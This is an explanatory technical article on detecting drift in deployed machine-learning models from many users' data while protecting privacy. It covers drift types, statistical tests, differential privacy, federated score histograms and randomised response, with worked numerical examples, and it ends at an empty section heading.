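# Detecting drift in deployed AI systems from many users' data while keeping each contribution private

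## What drift is and why detecting it can require private data

A machine-learning model learns a relation between inputs and answers from data gathered before its release. Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. It can lower a model's accuracy without producing any error message, because the software still runs and the outputs still look normal. Operators therefore monitor deployed models by comparing recent data or performance with an earlier record, but many do not do so systematically. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

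The evidence of drift is often on people's phones, in hospital records or in private conversations. The participants (the devices, people or institutions that hold the data) then have to detect it jointly. Each sends a limited report to a coordinator, which uses the reports to decide whether to raise an alarm. Computing statistics this way, while the data stays with the participants, is called federated analytics.

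Suppose a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category, runs on phones and sorts incoming messages into wanted and junk. Users normally correct 5% of its outputs, and then the rate rises to 8%. Something has probably changed, but we can't tell what from the correction rate alone.

### Kinds of drift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, many users might start to receive messages in a language that was rare in the training data. The mix of messages changes, but whether a given message is junk or wanted does not. Formally, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, where x is the input and y is the correct answer.

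Label shift is a change in how often each correct answer occurs. Before a shopping holiday, junk may rise from 10% to 20% of messages, while the junk messages still look like those from the month before. Here P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the seasonal rise and fall of influenza as a clinical example.

Concept drift occurs when the correct answer for a given input changes, that is, when P(y | x) changes. For example, once fraudsters copy the wording of a courier's delivery notices, a text with that wording that used to be wanted can be junk. A new medical guideline can also cause concept drift for a diagnostic model if it leads doctors to classify patients with the same measurements differently than before.

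These categories can overlap. Suppose a phrase occurs in 30% of junk messages and 5% of wanted ones. When junk is 10% of the traffic, a message with that phrase is junk with probability 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045), or 40%. When junk is 20% of the traffic, the figure is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%. The change in junk's share of traffic is enough to flip the best guess for this message from wanted to junk. Label shift therefore usually alters P(y | x) as well. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) counts such cases as concept drift because it defines the term as any change in P(y | x). Dolin and colleagues exclude them because they also require the distribution of inputs to stay the same. They suggest testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing the joint distribution of inputs and answers for concept drift. Where both may have happened, an analyst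 can check whether the distribution of inputs within each class has changed, because label shift alone does not change it. This check requires enough labelled cases in every class, and labelled cases are usually scarce.

Users may notice the same symptoms after a model change, even if the data has not changed. A model change is a change in the model or in the software that serves it, such as a new version or a server fault. Faults like those that degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025 could raise a correction rate from 5% to 8%, just as a new wave of fraud could. Leest and colleagues, who reviewed 94 studies of monitoring, use "unnatural drift" for the related problem of broken data pipelines and mismatched formats.

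Leest and colleagues use an example to show how little an engineer can learn from a drift alert alone. Visits by younger users suddenly drop in the logs used by a model that predicts which customers are likely to leave. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If someone altered a data format without telling anyone, the pipeline needs repair. The alert on page visits is identical in all three cases. Leest and colleagues conclude that many shifts do no harm, and that some failures produce no detectable shift.

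### Telling a change from chance

Detection starts from a reference period, an earlier stretch of data that stands for normal operation. Dolin and colleagues frame the comparison as a statistical test on two samples. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the reference data and the current data come from the same distribution. From the two samples the analyst computes a number T that tends to grow with the difference between them, and rejects H₀ when T exceeds a critical value c. For performance they propose a version with a tolerance:

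H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ and M₁ are the model's scores in the two periods, and τ is the largest drop the operator will accept. If the score is the share of outputs that users leave uncorrected, the phone classifier's score falls from 0.95 to 0.92. This drop of 0.03 would exceed the limit of an operator who set τ = 0.01.

The test can raise a false alarm (a Type I error) by rejecting H₀ when nothing has changed, or miss a change (a Type II error) by failing to reject H₀ when something has. In 100 outputs, a correction rate of 5% produces five corrections on average, but it produces eight or more about one time in eight, so raising the alarm at eight would cause many false alarms. A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Only more data or a better measurement reduces both errors. If the operator already knows the 5% rate precisely and sets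 no tolerance, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the rise to 8% needs roughly 380 outputs. This assumes the outputs are independent, which outputs from the same user seldom are.

Testing accuracy also requires correct answers, which often arrive late or never. Dolin and colleagues list the proxies that hospitals use: billing codes, laboratory results, or 30-day readmission in place of a 90-day outcome. These proxies are noisy and can degrade over time. A phone user's correction is also a proxy. If an app redesign makes the correction button easier to find, the correction rate will rise even though the messages and the classifier haven't changed.

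### What practitioners report

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, was written to record what people who monitor AI systems find difficult. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three online workshops from April and May 2025. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the individual workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by six kinds of monitoring and into gaps, barriers and open questions.

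Drift falls under functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended. Degradation and drift are hard to detect, high-quality ground truth (known correct answers to check against) is lacking, and tracking a system over a long time takes effort. Practitioners also have no agreed way to set a baseline or decide how large a deviation should trigger a review.

The NIST document is thin evidence about drift. Its entry on detecting drift relies on a sentence from Dolin and colleagues and two questions from attendees, and its entry on ground truth also relies partly on Dolin and colleagues, so it offers little independent support for their view. Dolin and colleagues deliberately leave out generative models, which are the main subject of Rao and colleagues. The workshops do show that practitioners in many organisations regard the problem as unsolved, but they produced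 no estimate of how often drift goes unnoticed.

Attendees warned that automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, tend to get no reply, or replies only from unhappy users. A 5% correction rate for the phone classifier may therefore be far from its true error rate. The correction rate can still be used to detect drift, provided that users' correction habits stay constant. Attendees also complained about having to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, which is how customers experience the problem of model change.

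At the workshops, an attendee asked whether one could judge a system's reliability from its logs, and how to do so while preserving privacy. Rao and colleagues, citing a paper by Pratt and Tanjaya, add that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that its privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. Removing names is not enough, since timestamps and details of activity can help an outsider identify the user.

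### Who holds the data

In federated learning, participants train a model together without pooling their data. The literature distinguishes two settings, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls cross-device and cross-silo. Monitoring has the same two settings. In the cross-device setting, the participants are phones or other small devices, up to ten billion of them. Only a fraction are reachable at any moment, often depending on the time of day. A given device will probably take part only once in a task, and 5% or more of those that begin a round of computation fail or drop out.

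In the cross-silo setting, the participants are typically 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks. They are nearly always reachable, and the coordinator knows them by name. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds of organisations and notes that each device may hold less private data than an organisation does.

An app's operator could in principle upload all its users' data and inspect it. Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024) write in *Federated Analytics in Practice* that large companies increasingly avoid this because users expect careful handling of their data and because laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and ePrivacy Directive and the California Consumer Privacy Act constrain it. In the system they built at Meta, the owner of Facebook, an analyst writes a query, users' phones run it on their own data, and each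 phone sends back only a small encrypted result. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that can prove which program it runs, combines the results before anyone at the company sees them. Srinivas and colleagues tested the system on nearly 100 million Android devices and say an analyst can get from query to result within a day. Data sharing between institutions is more often prohibited outright, and *Federated Learning for Healthcare Domain* (2022) presents the cross-silo setting as the answer for organisations bound by such privacy and security rules.

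Participants can't reliably detect drift by each watching only their own data, because each has too little of it. Suppose one phone classifies 20 messages a week. Its user makes one correction a week on average at the old rate and 1.6 at the new rate. To keep false alarms below 5% of weeks, the phone could raise an alarm only after four or more corrections in a week, which would happen in only about 7% of weeks after the change. Collecting the 380 outputs from the earlier calculation would take 19 weeks. Even then, the phone's data would not be enough to distinguish a general drift from a change in its owner's life, such as a new job with new correspondents.

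Ten thousand such phones produce 200,000 outputs in a week, and the expected number of corrections rises from 10,000 to 16,000. If the outputs are independent, the standard deviation due to chance is only about 100, so the increase is unmistakable.

A hospital has far more data than a phone, but it can still have too few confirmed answers. A hospital that confirms 30 diagnoses a month needs about thirteen months to gather 380, while ten such hospitals together need less than six weeks. The shortage is worse when a failure affects only a subgroup of patients, because each hospital may treat only a handful of them. Leest and colleagues describe such failures as a common way for a problem to stay hidden from overall figures.

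### Differential privacy

Published statistics can reveal a user's data even if the raw data never leaves their phone. Suppose the coordinator publishes a daily count of users who corrected the classifier's most recent output. The count is 500 on Monday. One new user joins overnight, nobody else's data changes, and the count is 501 on Tuesday. Anyone who knows who joined can then infer that this person corrected the classifier. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the reports, would not prevent this, because the inference requires only the sums.

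Differential privacy deals with the problem by adding randomness to what the coordinator publishes. Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection*, applied it to the search for a change in a stream of sensitive records, such as hospital visits or activity inside a home. Their definition begins with neighbouring databases, X and X′, which differ in at most one entry. A randomised algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

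Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ is zero, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely with one version of a person's entry as with another. This factor is 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. Suppose an observer knows every other entry and thinks the remaining user is equally likely to have made a correction or not. After seeing the published result, the observer can be at most 52% sure which is true at ε = 0.1, and at most 73% sure at ε = 1. A positive δ permits a small departure from this bound. δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of participants, because otherwise an algorithm could satisfy the definition while publishing a few people's records in full.

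How much randomness a statistic needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that a change in one entry can move it:

Δf = max |f(X) − f(X′)| over all neighbours X and X′

For a count, Δf is 1. The Laplace mechanism publishes f(X) plus a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale b = Δf/ε. The distribution's density, (1/(2b))·exp(−|x|/b), peaks sharply at zero and falls exponentially on both sides, and its standard deviation is √2·b.

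The count of corrections shows why this works. Let z be the published number. The density of z when the true count is 500, divided by its density when the true count is 501, equals exp(ε(|z − 501| − |z − 500|)). The distances from z to 500 and to 501 differ by at most 1, so the ratio is at most e^ε for every z.

With 10,000 phones contributing one output each, drift raises the expected count from 500 to 800. The noise added for privacy has a standard deviation of 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1, both less than the ordinary chance variation of about 22. But the noise does not shrink with the group. Among 100 phones the expected count rises only from 5 to 8, which is too small a change to detect under the same noise of 14 at ε = 0.1. These figures assume that everyone trusts a coordinator to see the exact total and add the noise once. If each phone has to randomise its own report, the total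 noise is much larger.

### The unit of privacy

The definition protects one entry, and the unit of privacy is the choice of what counts as an entry. Under NIST's *event-level privacy*, neighbouring databases differ in one event, such as a single transaction or row. For the phone classifier, an event would be one output, corrected or not.

Suppose each phone now contributes 20 outputs. If the unit is one output, the count of corrections still has sensitivity 1 and the noise still has scale 1/ε. But a user's whole week is 20 entries, so replacing it with a completely different week takes up to 20 steps between neighbouring databases. Each step can multiply the probability of a given noisy count by e^ε, so the guarantee for the user is e^(20ε). In general, ε for one item can weaken to mε for a user who contributes m items. At ε = 1 and m = 20, the permitted factor is about 485 million, which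 is effectively no protection. A user who goes from no corrections to 20 shifts the total by 20, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 will not hide that from someone who knows the rest of the data.

To protect the user, the coordinator can treat everything the user contributes as one entry. The sensitivity becomes 20, the scale 20/ε, and the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 28, which is tiny compared with a rise of 6,000 corrections among 10,000 phones. This approach requires a cap on each user's contribution, because a user with 500 outputs would otherwise raise the sensitivity to 500. The phone must discard or down-weight whatever exceeds the cap. Hospitals face the same choice between protecting a visit and protecting a patient, with the complication that one patient may appear in several hospitals' records.

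A user's contributions also add up over time, which weakens the privacy guarantee. A guarantee of ε = 1 for everything a user sends in a week becomes ε = 52 for a user who takes part every week for a year.

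## Choosing what each participant measures

Every report reduces a user's privacy, so an operator cannot collect everything from users' phones and decide later what to examine. Instead, the operator chooses in advance a few numbers for each phone to compute from its messages and send. Drift that doesn't change those numbers goes undetected, no matter how many phones take part.

A phone can compute some signals from its inputs alone, but it needs the correct answers to compute others. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes the trade-off for concept drift. Tracking error rates measures a loss of performance directly but requires correct answers. Methods that compare distributions don't need those answers, but the shifts they find may not affect performance.

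### Signals computed from inputs alone

The simplest report describes the input. Each phone assigns a message to one of a fixed set of bins based on some property, such as length or language, and the coordinator adds up the counts. The histogram reveals covariate shift in that property and can also reveal label shift. For example, if junk messages tend to be short, an increase in junk means more short messages. The histogram misses changes in any property that the designers didn't list in advance.

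A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before producing an output. Summaries of these numbers can reveal covariate shift in properties that no engineer chose to track, such as phrasing. *Unsupervised Incremental Learning with Dual Concept Drift Detection for Identifying Anomalous Sequences* (2024) compares the distribution of each number in two windows of data. Such summaries miss changes in information that the network has learned to discard. Updating the model also changes the numbers, even if the data stays the same, so the operator needs a new reference after every update.

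Predicted classes respond to label shift. Suppose the phone classifier catches 80% of junk and wrongly flags one wanted message in 30. When junk rises from 10% to 20% of traffic, the share of messages the classifier flags rises from 11% to about 19%. But opposite errors cancel, so if the classifier starts to miss 100 more junk messages and flag 100 more wanted ones, the share stays the same.

Most classifiers also output a score between 0 and 1, and scores near 0.5 indicate doubt. Doubt often grows when inputs become unfamiliar, so confidence is a useful but unreliable signal of covariate shift. Varshney and Torra (2024) point out in *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* that a network can give a wrong answer a high probability on data unlike its training data. An operator can instead run a second model beside the first and count how often they disagree. *STUDD*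 (2021) uses a second model that learns to imitate the first. However, two models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer.

None of these signals can detect pure concept drift. If P(x) stays the same and only P(y | x) changes, a fixed classifier receives the same mix of messages and produces the same outputs with the same confidence. In practice, concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs. For example, fraudsters who copy courier notices also increase the number of messages that look like courier notices. Monitors without labels can detect this change, but *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) warns that they are prone to false alarms because noise is hard to distinguish from a real change in distribution.

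### Signals that depend on an answer

User corrections carry some information about the right answer, so they can reveal concept drift, as well as any covariate or label shift that causes more errors. They miss errors that users overlook or don't bother to correct.

Loss on labelled cases is the most direct signal. It measures how far an output was from a known correct answer. It can be scored as 0 for right and 1 for wrong, or as log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct answer. Loss can reveal harm from every kind of drift, but only once the labels arrive and only among the kinds of cases that someone labels.

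Some applications produce labels during normal use. According to *Federated Analytics* (Elkordy, Ezzeldin and colleagues, 2023), Google evaluated the next-word predictions of Gboard, its phone keyboard, against what people typed next. The paper defines accuracy across participants as the average of their local accuracies, weighted by how many examples each participant holds. Without the weights, a phone with two messages would count as much as a phone with 200.

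### Bounding the report

The noise grows with a report's sensitivity, so every report needs a limit. Corrections and predicted classes are naturally limited, but log loss grows indefinitely as the probability given to the correct answer approaches zero, so the phone has to cap it. A cap of 5 takes effect when that probability is below about 0.7%, and the total then understates the worst errors. The phone also scales down any internal representation whose length as a vector exceeds a limit C.

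The table takes one output as the unit of privacy.

| Signal | Report for one output | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of one feature | 1 in one bin, 0 in the others | 2 |
| Histograms of k features | 1 in one bin of each histogram | 2k |
| Internal representation | Vector of length C or less | 2C (straight-line distance) |
| Predicted class (junk or wanted) | 1 for junk, 0 for wanted | 1 |
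| Confidence | Score from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Disagreement between two models | 1 if they differ, 0 if not | 1 |
| User correction | 1 if corrected, 0 if not | 1 |
| Log loss | Loss capped at L | L |

The histogram has a sensitivity of 2 because a replaced message leaves one bin and enters another. Histograms of 50 features have a combined sensitivity of 100, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise in every bin has a standard deviation of 141. If 10,000 phones report one message each, a bin that holds 5% of messages has an expected count of 500. A rise to 6% would add only 100, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise. A count of corrections at the same ε has noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4. An operator who measures everything because they are unsure what to measure therefore gets much noisier results.

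Free text is harder to sort into bins. One option is to have a language model rate each conversation, and then to count the ratings as if they were predicted classes.

### Changes that appear only in combination

Even a complete set of feature histograms can miss covariate shift. Suppose the phones record whether a message contains a link and whether its sender is unknown.

| Message | Reference period | Current period |
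|---|---|---|
| Link, unknown sender | 10% | 40% |
| Link, known sender | 40% | 10% |
| No link, unknown sender | 40% | 10% |
| No link, known sender | 10% | 40% |

In both periods, half the messages contain a link and half come from unknown senders, so neither feature's histogram (its marginal distribution) has changed. But links from unknown senders are four times as common in the second period, which matters a great deal for junk filtering. The total variation distance between the two joint distributions, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

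With two yes-or-no features, each phone can report which of the four combinations it saw. With 20 there are over a million combinations, and most cells would contain only noise. Many monitors therefore test each feature separately, often with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in the two periods. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, note that testing features separately misses drift that affects only the correlations between them. They also describe a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions.

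A fast version of MMD uses random features. For each random feature, the computer multiplies a message's features by a set of random weights, adds up the products and a random shift, and takes the cosine. A few hundred such cosines describe each message. The test statistic is the squared distance between their averages in the two periods:

‖h̄(reference) − h̄(current)‖²

where h̄ is the list of averages. Because each cosine acts on a weighted sum of all the features, it depends on how they combine. In the example, code each feature as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and suppose both weights are π/2 and the shift is zero. The cosine is then −1 when the features agree and +1 when they differ. Its average is 0.6 in the reference period and −0.6 in the current one.

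Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tried five tests on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. The table has no column of real outcomes, so they constructed a label using two rules. The old rule was based on visual similarity and labeled about 22% of rows positive, while the new rule was based on textual similarity and labeled about 45% positive. They left the features unchanged and switched part of the data to the new rule suddenly, gradually, incrementally or in recurring spells. The strong version of each of these four patterns flipped between 5.2% and 10.3% of all labels, and the weak version between 0.29% and 0.57%. They split the data into 50 consecutive buckets and compared each, including its labels, with a fixed reference sample.

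Under strong drift, random-feature MMD had an average correlation of 0.940 with the amount of drift in each bucket. It raised an alarm in 80.4% of the buckets with drift (the true positive rate) and in 3.2% of those without (the false positive rate). It detected no weak drift, and its true positive rate across all eight scenarios was 40.2%. The false positive rate is uncertain because Pullu and colleagues ran each scenario once and set the alarm threshold on drift-free buckets that also count towards the reported rate. In most scenarios only 29 buckets were free of drift, so one false alarm gives a rate of 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 17.2%.

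The feature-by-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm in every bucket, with or without drift. Two identifier columns differed between the reference sample and the buckets, and this difference masked the signal from the label. Pullu and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the huge number of distinct identifiers or how they had drawn the samples.

The label's frequency also changed in the Trendyol experiment, which weakens the result as evidence for joint testing. Based on the published settings, the share of positive labels should have risen from 22% to about 32% in a bucket with full strong drift, and a simple count of positive labels could have revealed that. Pullu and colleagues also tested artificial streams in which P(x) was fixed. In two of the five families of streams, the feature-by-feature test detected no drift even though it included the class, while the joint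 tests detected the drift in every stream. Pullu and colleagues concede that separating the effect of class frequency from that of the link between class and features would take a further experiment.

The study distributed its work across machines in one computing cluster with access to every row, and nobody added noise, so it does not demonstrate privacy. The method does suit private collection, since every cosine lies between −1 and 1 and the coordinator needs only sums. Estimating a distance from noisy sums is a separate problem, and the study gives no evidence of how much the noise would reduce accuracy.

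### Uncertainty from "integrally private" models

Varshney and Torra built an early detector that raises an alarm without labels and uses integral privacy rather than differential privacy. Integral privacy requires that several datasets with no record in common could each have produced the same model, so someone who obtains the model cannot tell which dataset produced it. Separately trained neural networks are almost never identical, so they treat two networks as the same if their parameters differ by at most a small distance Δ.

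One method splits the training data into separate samples and trains a network on each, all from the same starting point. It groups networks that lie within Δ of one another and averages each of the largest groups into one model. These models form an ensemble. For each new input, the method computes the entropy of the ensemble's predictions, which is highest when the models are least certain. It passes the entropy to ADWIN, a standard algorithm that raises an alarm when recent values differ significantly from earlier ones. The operator requests correct labels and retrains only after an alarm.

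On insect-sensor data with abrupt changes, the larger of Varshney and Torra's two network designs flagged 14 changes. ADWIN with every true label flagged 24, and differentially private models with ε of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 flagged none. On an artificial stream called Sine, the ensemble again flagged 14, while the differentially private models flagged between 21 and 31 and ADWIN with labels flagged 28. Varshney and Torra don't report how many of the flags were right, so we can't tell from these counts which method detects drift best. The networks were also tiny, with at most 40 hidden neurons.

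Integral privacy protects the records used to train the models, but not the new inputs, whose uncertainty values reach the detector without noise. It also sets no limit like ε on what an output can reveal. All the samples came from one dataset in one place, so the experiment did not involve separate participants. Phones could run such an ensemble and report its entropy, which is at most one bit for two classes, but the reports would still need differential privacy. The ensemble would also still miss pure concept drift because it uses only inputs.

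### Accuracy and calibration from score histograms

When participants do have labels, they can measure performance together without revealing those labels. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (Cormode and Markov, 2023) shows how to do this with histograms of the classifier's scores. For example, 10,000 phones might each hold one message that the user has confirmed as junk or wanted.

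1. The coordinator divides the range of scores from 0 to 1 into halves, quarters, eighths and so on, down to a chosen level of detail.
2. Each phone scores its message and marks the segment that contains the score at every level. It keeps one record for junk and one for wanted messages, and fills in only the record for the class its user confirmed.
3. The phones send both records in protected form. Secure aggregation alone gives the coordinator exact totals. For differential privacy, each phone can add a small share of the noise before secure aggregation, or, under local privacy, enough noise to protect its own report.
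4. From the totals, the coordinator forms B buckets that hold roughly equal numbers of messages. Bucket i contains pᵢ junk and nᵢ wanted messages.
5. The coordinator computes the performance measures from these counts.

If the classifier calls a message junk when its score is at least T, and there are M messages in all, then

accuracy = (sum of pᵢ at or above T + sum of nᵢ below T) / M

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 messages are junk, that 800 of these score at least T, and that 8,700 of the 9,000 wanted messages score below it. The accuracy is 95%. If the counts later fall to 600 and 8,600, accuracy drops only to 92%, but recall, the share of junk that the classifier catches, drops from 80% to 60%. A filter that labeled every message as wanted would catch no junk but still be 90% accurate. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025) therefore extends the method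 to curves that show the trade-off between kinds of error at every threshold.

The same buckets can be used to calibrate the scores, so that about 60% of messages with a calibrated score of 0.6 should be junk. The coordinator replaces each score in bucket i with pᵢ/(pᵢ + nᵢ). If a bucket held 60% junk in the reference period and now holds 40%, the relation between scores and answers has changed. Either label shift or concept drift can cause this change, and a histogram of scores without labels would not show it.

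The number of buckets involves a compromise. Wide buckets blur the position of the threshold, an error of about 1/B, while each extra bucket adds noise. When the phones share the noise, the total error in accuracy is of the order of

1/B + √B/(εM)

The two terms balance at B = (εM)^(2/3), which leaves an error of about (εM)^(−2/3). Ignoring constant factors, that is 0.002 for 10,000 phones at ε = 1. Under local privacy the error is about ε^(−2/3)·M^(−1/3), or 0.046, which is larger than the 0.03 drop the operator wants to detect.

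Cormode and Markov's simulations support this pattern. They used three artificial datasets of 600,000 to a million rows, one of them about email spam, and gave each simulated participant one example. Good accuracy required more than 10,000 participants with shared noise at ε = 1, and more than 100,000 with local noise even at the weaker privacy of ε = 5. The two classes were about equally common in all three datasets, so a filter whose traffic is only 10% junk would need more participants to measure recall equally well. The privacy guarantee covers a single example, so it weakens for a user who contributes several.

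The method requires a correct label for every message it counts. Cormode and Markov suggest checking deployed models against user behaviour such as clicks, which arrive almost immediately. But users of a junk filter rarely confirm that it was right, so its operator may count every uncorrected output as correct. If users correct only half the errors, a classifier with 90% accuracy will then appear to have 95%.

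### The correction rate as a working signal

Suppose the phone operator measures corrections. Once a week, each of 10,000 phones picks one of its outputs from that week at random and reports 1 if the user corrected it and 0 if not. As before, drift raises the expected total from 500 to 800. Replacing a user's entire week of data changes the total by at most 1, so noise of scale 1/ε protects the whole week and not just one message. However, a phone with 20 outputs leaves 19 of them unused. The result also describes the average user rather than the average message, since heavy users count no more than light ones.

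The correction rate c depends on more than the classifier's error rate e:

c = e·s + (1 − e)·f

Here s is the share of errors that users correct, and f is the share of correct outputs that they "correct" anyway, for example by marking a newsletter they once signed up for as junk. If f is zero, an error rate of 10% with half the errors corrected gives the reference correction rate of 5%. If errors rise to 16%, with half still corrected, the correction rate rises to 8%. But it also rises to 8% if the error rate stays at 10% and users begin to correct 80% of errors, perhaps because the button has become easier to find. And if errors double to 20% while weary users correct only a quarter of them, the correction rate stays at 5% and the coordinator detects no change.

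Users are also more likely to notice some errors than others. They see junk that reaches the inbox but may miss a wanted message in the junk folder. If drift makes the filter too strict, users may even make fewer corrections, because less junk reaches the inbox and the new errors are in the junk folder, where few people look.

The operator can check for this by asking a small panel of volunteers to label a random sample of outputs in each period, including some from the junk folder. A sample of 1,000 outputs with a 10% error rate contains about 100 errors. That is enough to estimate s with a standard error of about five percentage points, so the operator can tell whether users correct 50% of errors or 80%.

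## Protecting the reports and counting the cost in accuracy

The phone operator's weekly report is only one bit, but it still reveals whether a user corrected the chosen output, even if the raw messages stay on the phone. Anything a participant computes from its data and sends, including a model update in federated learning, carries some information about that data.

### What a shared model can reveal

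Brunner and Montuoro (2024), in *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue*, tested whether one participant can tell from a shared model that another participant's data has drifted. In their scenario, competing manufacturers train a model together to predict defective components, and a supplier coordinates the training. A manufacturer's defect rate changes when it introduces a new component or improves its process, and it may not want competitors to know when that happens. The attacker is an "honest but curious" competitor that follows the training procedure but studies the models every participant receives.

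The experiments used three public datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and Census (income records). About halfway through training, one participant's balance of even-numbered and odd-numbered classes changed, which is a label shift. Brunner and Montuoro then compared two signals available to the attacker: the shared model's loss on validation data, which is the usual measure of performance, and how much the model's internals changed from one training round to the next. With two participants, subtle shifts on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST barely affected the loss but visibly changed the internals. On Census, the internals were again more sensitive, but the loss also reacted a little.

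The shift remained visible in further tests with three, five and ten participants. The hardest case was the test with five, where only one participant shifted, because three shifted at once in the test with ten. Brunner and Montuoro say the attack would not scale to thousands of participants because each one would have too little influence on the shared model.

The evidence shows that the leak exists, but not how often a competitor would guess correctly. The results are averages of three runs and don't include a false-alarm rate. The most revealing internal measure differed between datasets, and on two of them a subtle shift sometimes produced a stronger signal than a severe one.

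Encrypting the updates would not prevent this leak, since every participant has to receive the finished model. Brunner and Montuoro suggest differential privacy as a defence but did not test it. Noise that hides one component's record does not hide a change in the defect rate across thousands of components. To hide that change, the noise has to mask the company's entire contribution. If ten companies each contribute a rate between 0 and 1, Laplace noise at ε = 1 then gives their average a typical error of 14 percentage points, which makes the average useless for detecting drift.

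Phones are an easier case because there are so many of them. The coordinator wants to detect a change in the whole group and doesn't need to know any one phone's answer. Suppose 100,000 phones each report on one randomly chosen output, and users correct 5% of outputs. The estimated rate then has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.07 percentage points from sampling alone. If users trust the coordinator with their true answers, the Laplace noise it adds at ε = 1 has a negligible standard deviation of 0.0014 percentage points.

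But a coordinator that holds the true answers can misuse them, or someone can steal them. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) calls this arrangement the central model and distinguishes it from local and distributed models that require less trust.

### Randomised response

In the local model, each phone randomises its own answer before sending it. The simplest method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. The phone reports its true bit with probability q and the opposite bit with probability 1 − q, where

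q = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, q is 0.731, so a phone reports 1 with probability 0.731 if its user made a correction and with probability 0.269 otherwise. The ratio of these probabilities is e^ε, so the method satisfies the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

The false answers push the total far from the truth, but by a predictable amount. If c is the true correction rate, the expected share of ones is

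r = q·c + (1 − q)(1 − c) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)·c

The coordinator solves this equation for c, using the share of ones it actually received:

estimated c = (r − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

At a 5% correction rate, 100,000 phones should send about 29,205 ones, although only 5,000 users made a correction. At 8%, they should send about 30,591, so 3,000 extra corrections produce only 1,386 extra ones.

The same calculation gives the error of the estimate. Each report is a 0 or a 1, so the share of ones among n reports has variance r(1 − r)/n. Dividing by 2q − 1, which is 0.462 at ε = 1, more than doubles the standard error. After some algebra, the standard error of the estimated rate is

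√( [c(1 − c) + e^ε/(e^ε − 1)²] / n )

The first term in the brackets comes from ordinary sampling error, and the second from the noise added for privacy. At c = 0.05 and ε = 1, they are 0.0475 and 0.921. With 100,000 phones, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.07 from sampling alone. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, local privacy needs about 20 times as many phones, or roughly two million, to match the precision of 100,000 phones without it.

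The price depends strongly on ε. The standard errors in this table are in percentage points, for 100,000 phones and a 5% rate.

| ε | Chance that a phone reports the truth | Error with local privacy | Error with a trusted coordinator | Phones needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3.16 | 0.07 | about 2,000 times as many |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 | 0.07 | about 20 times as many |
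| 3 | 95.3% | 0.10 | 0.07 | about twice as many |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.07 | 0.07 | about the same |

At ε = 1, a rise from 5% to 8% is nearly ten standard errors, so reports from 100,000 phones would easily reveal it. Smaller changes are harder to detect, as is drift in smaller groups. If the drift affects only 5,000 phones set to one language, the standard error for that group is 1.4 percentage points with local privacy and 0.3 with a trusted coordinator. At ε = 0.1, even 100,000 reports aren't enough to detect the 3-point rise reliably. At ε = 10, local privacy barely reduces accuracy but offers almost no protection, because a phone would give the false answer only about once in 22,000 reports.

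With randomised response, the coordinator receives a separate report from each phone and may know whose it is, but can't be sure it is true. This protection holds even if a thief steals the whole database. The user has to trust the app to randomise properly. The phone should store its randomised answer and resend it if the coordinator asks about the same output again. If it drew a new answer each time, the coordinator could average the answers and work out the true one.

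### Secure aggregation

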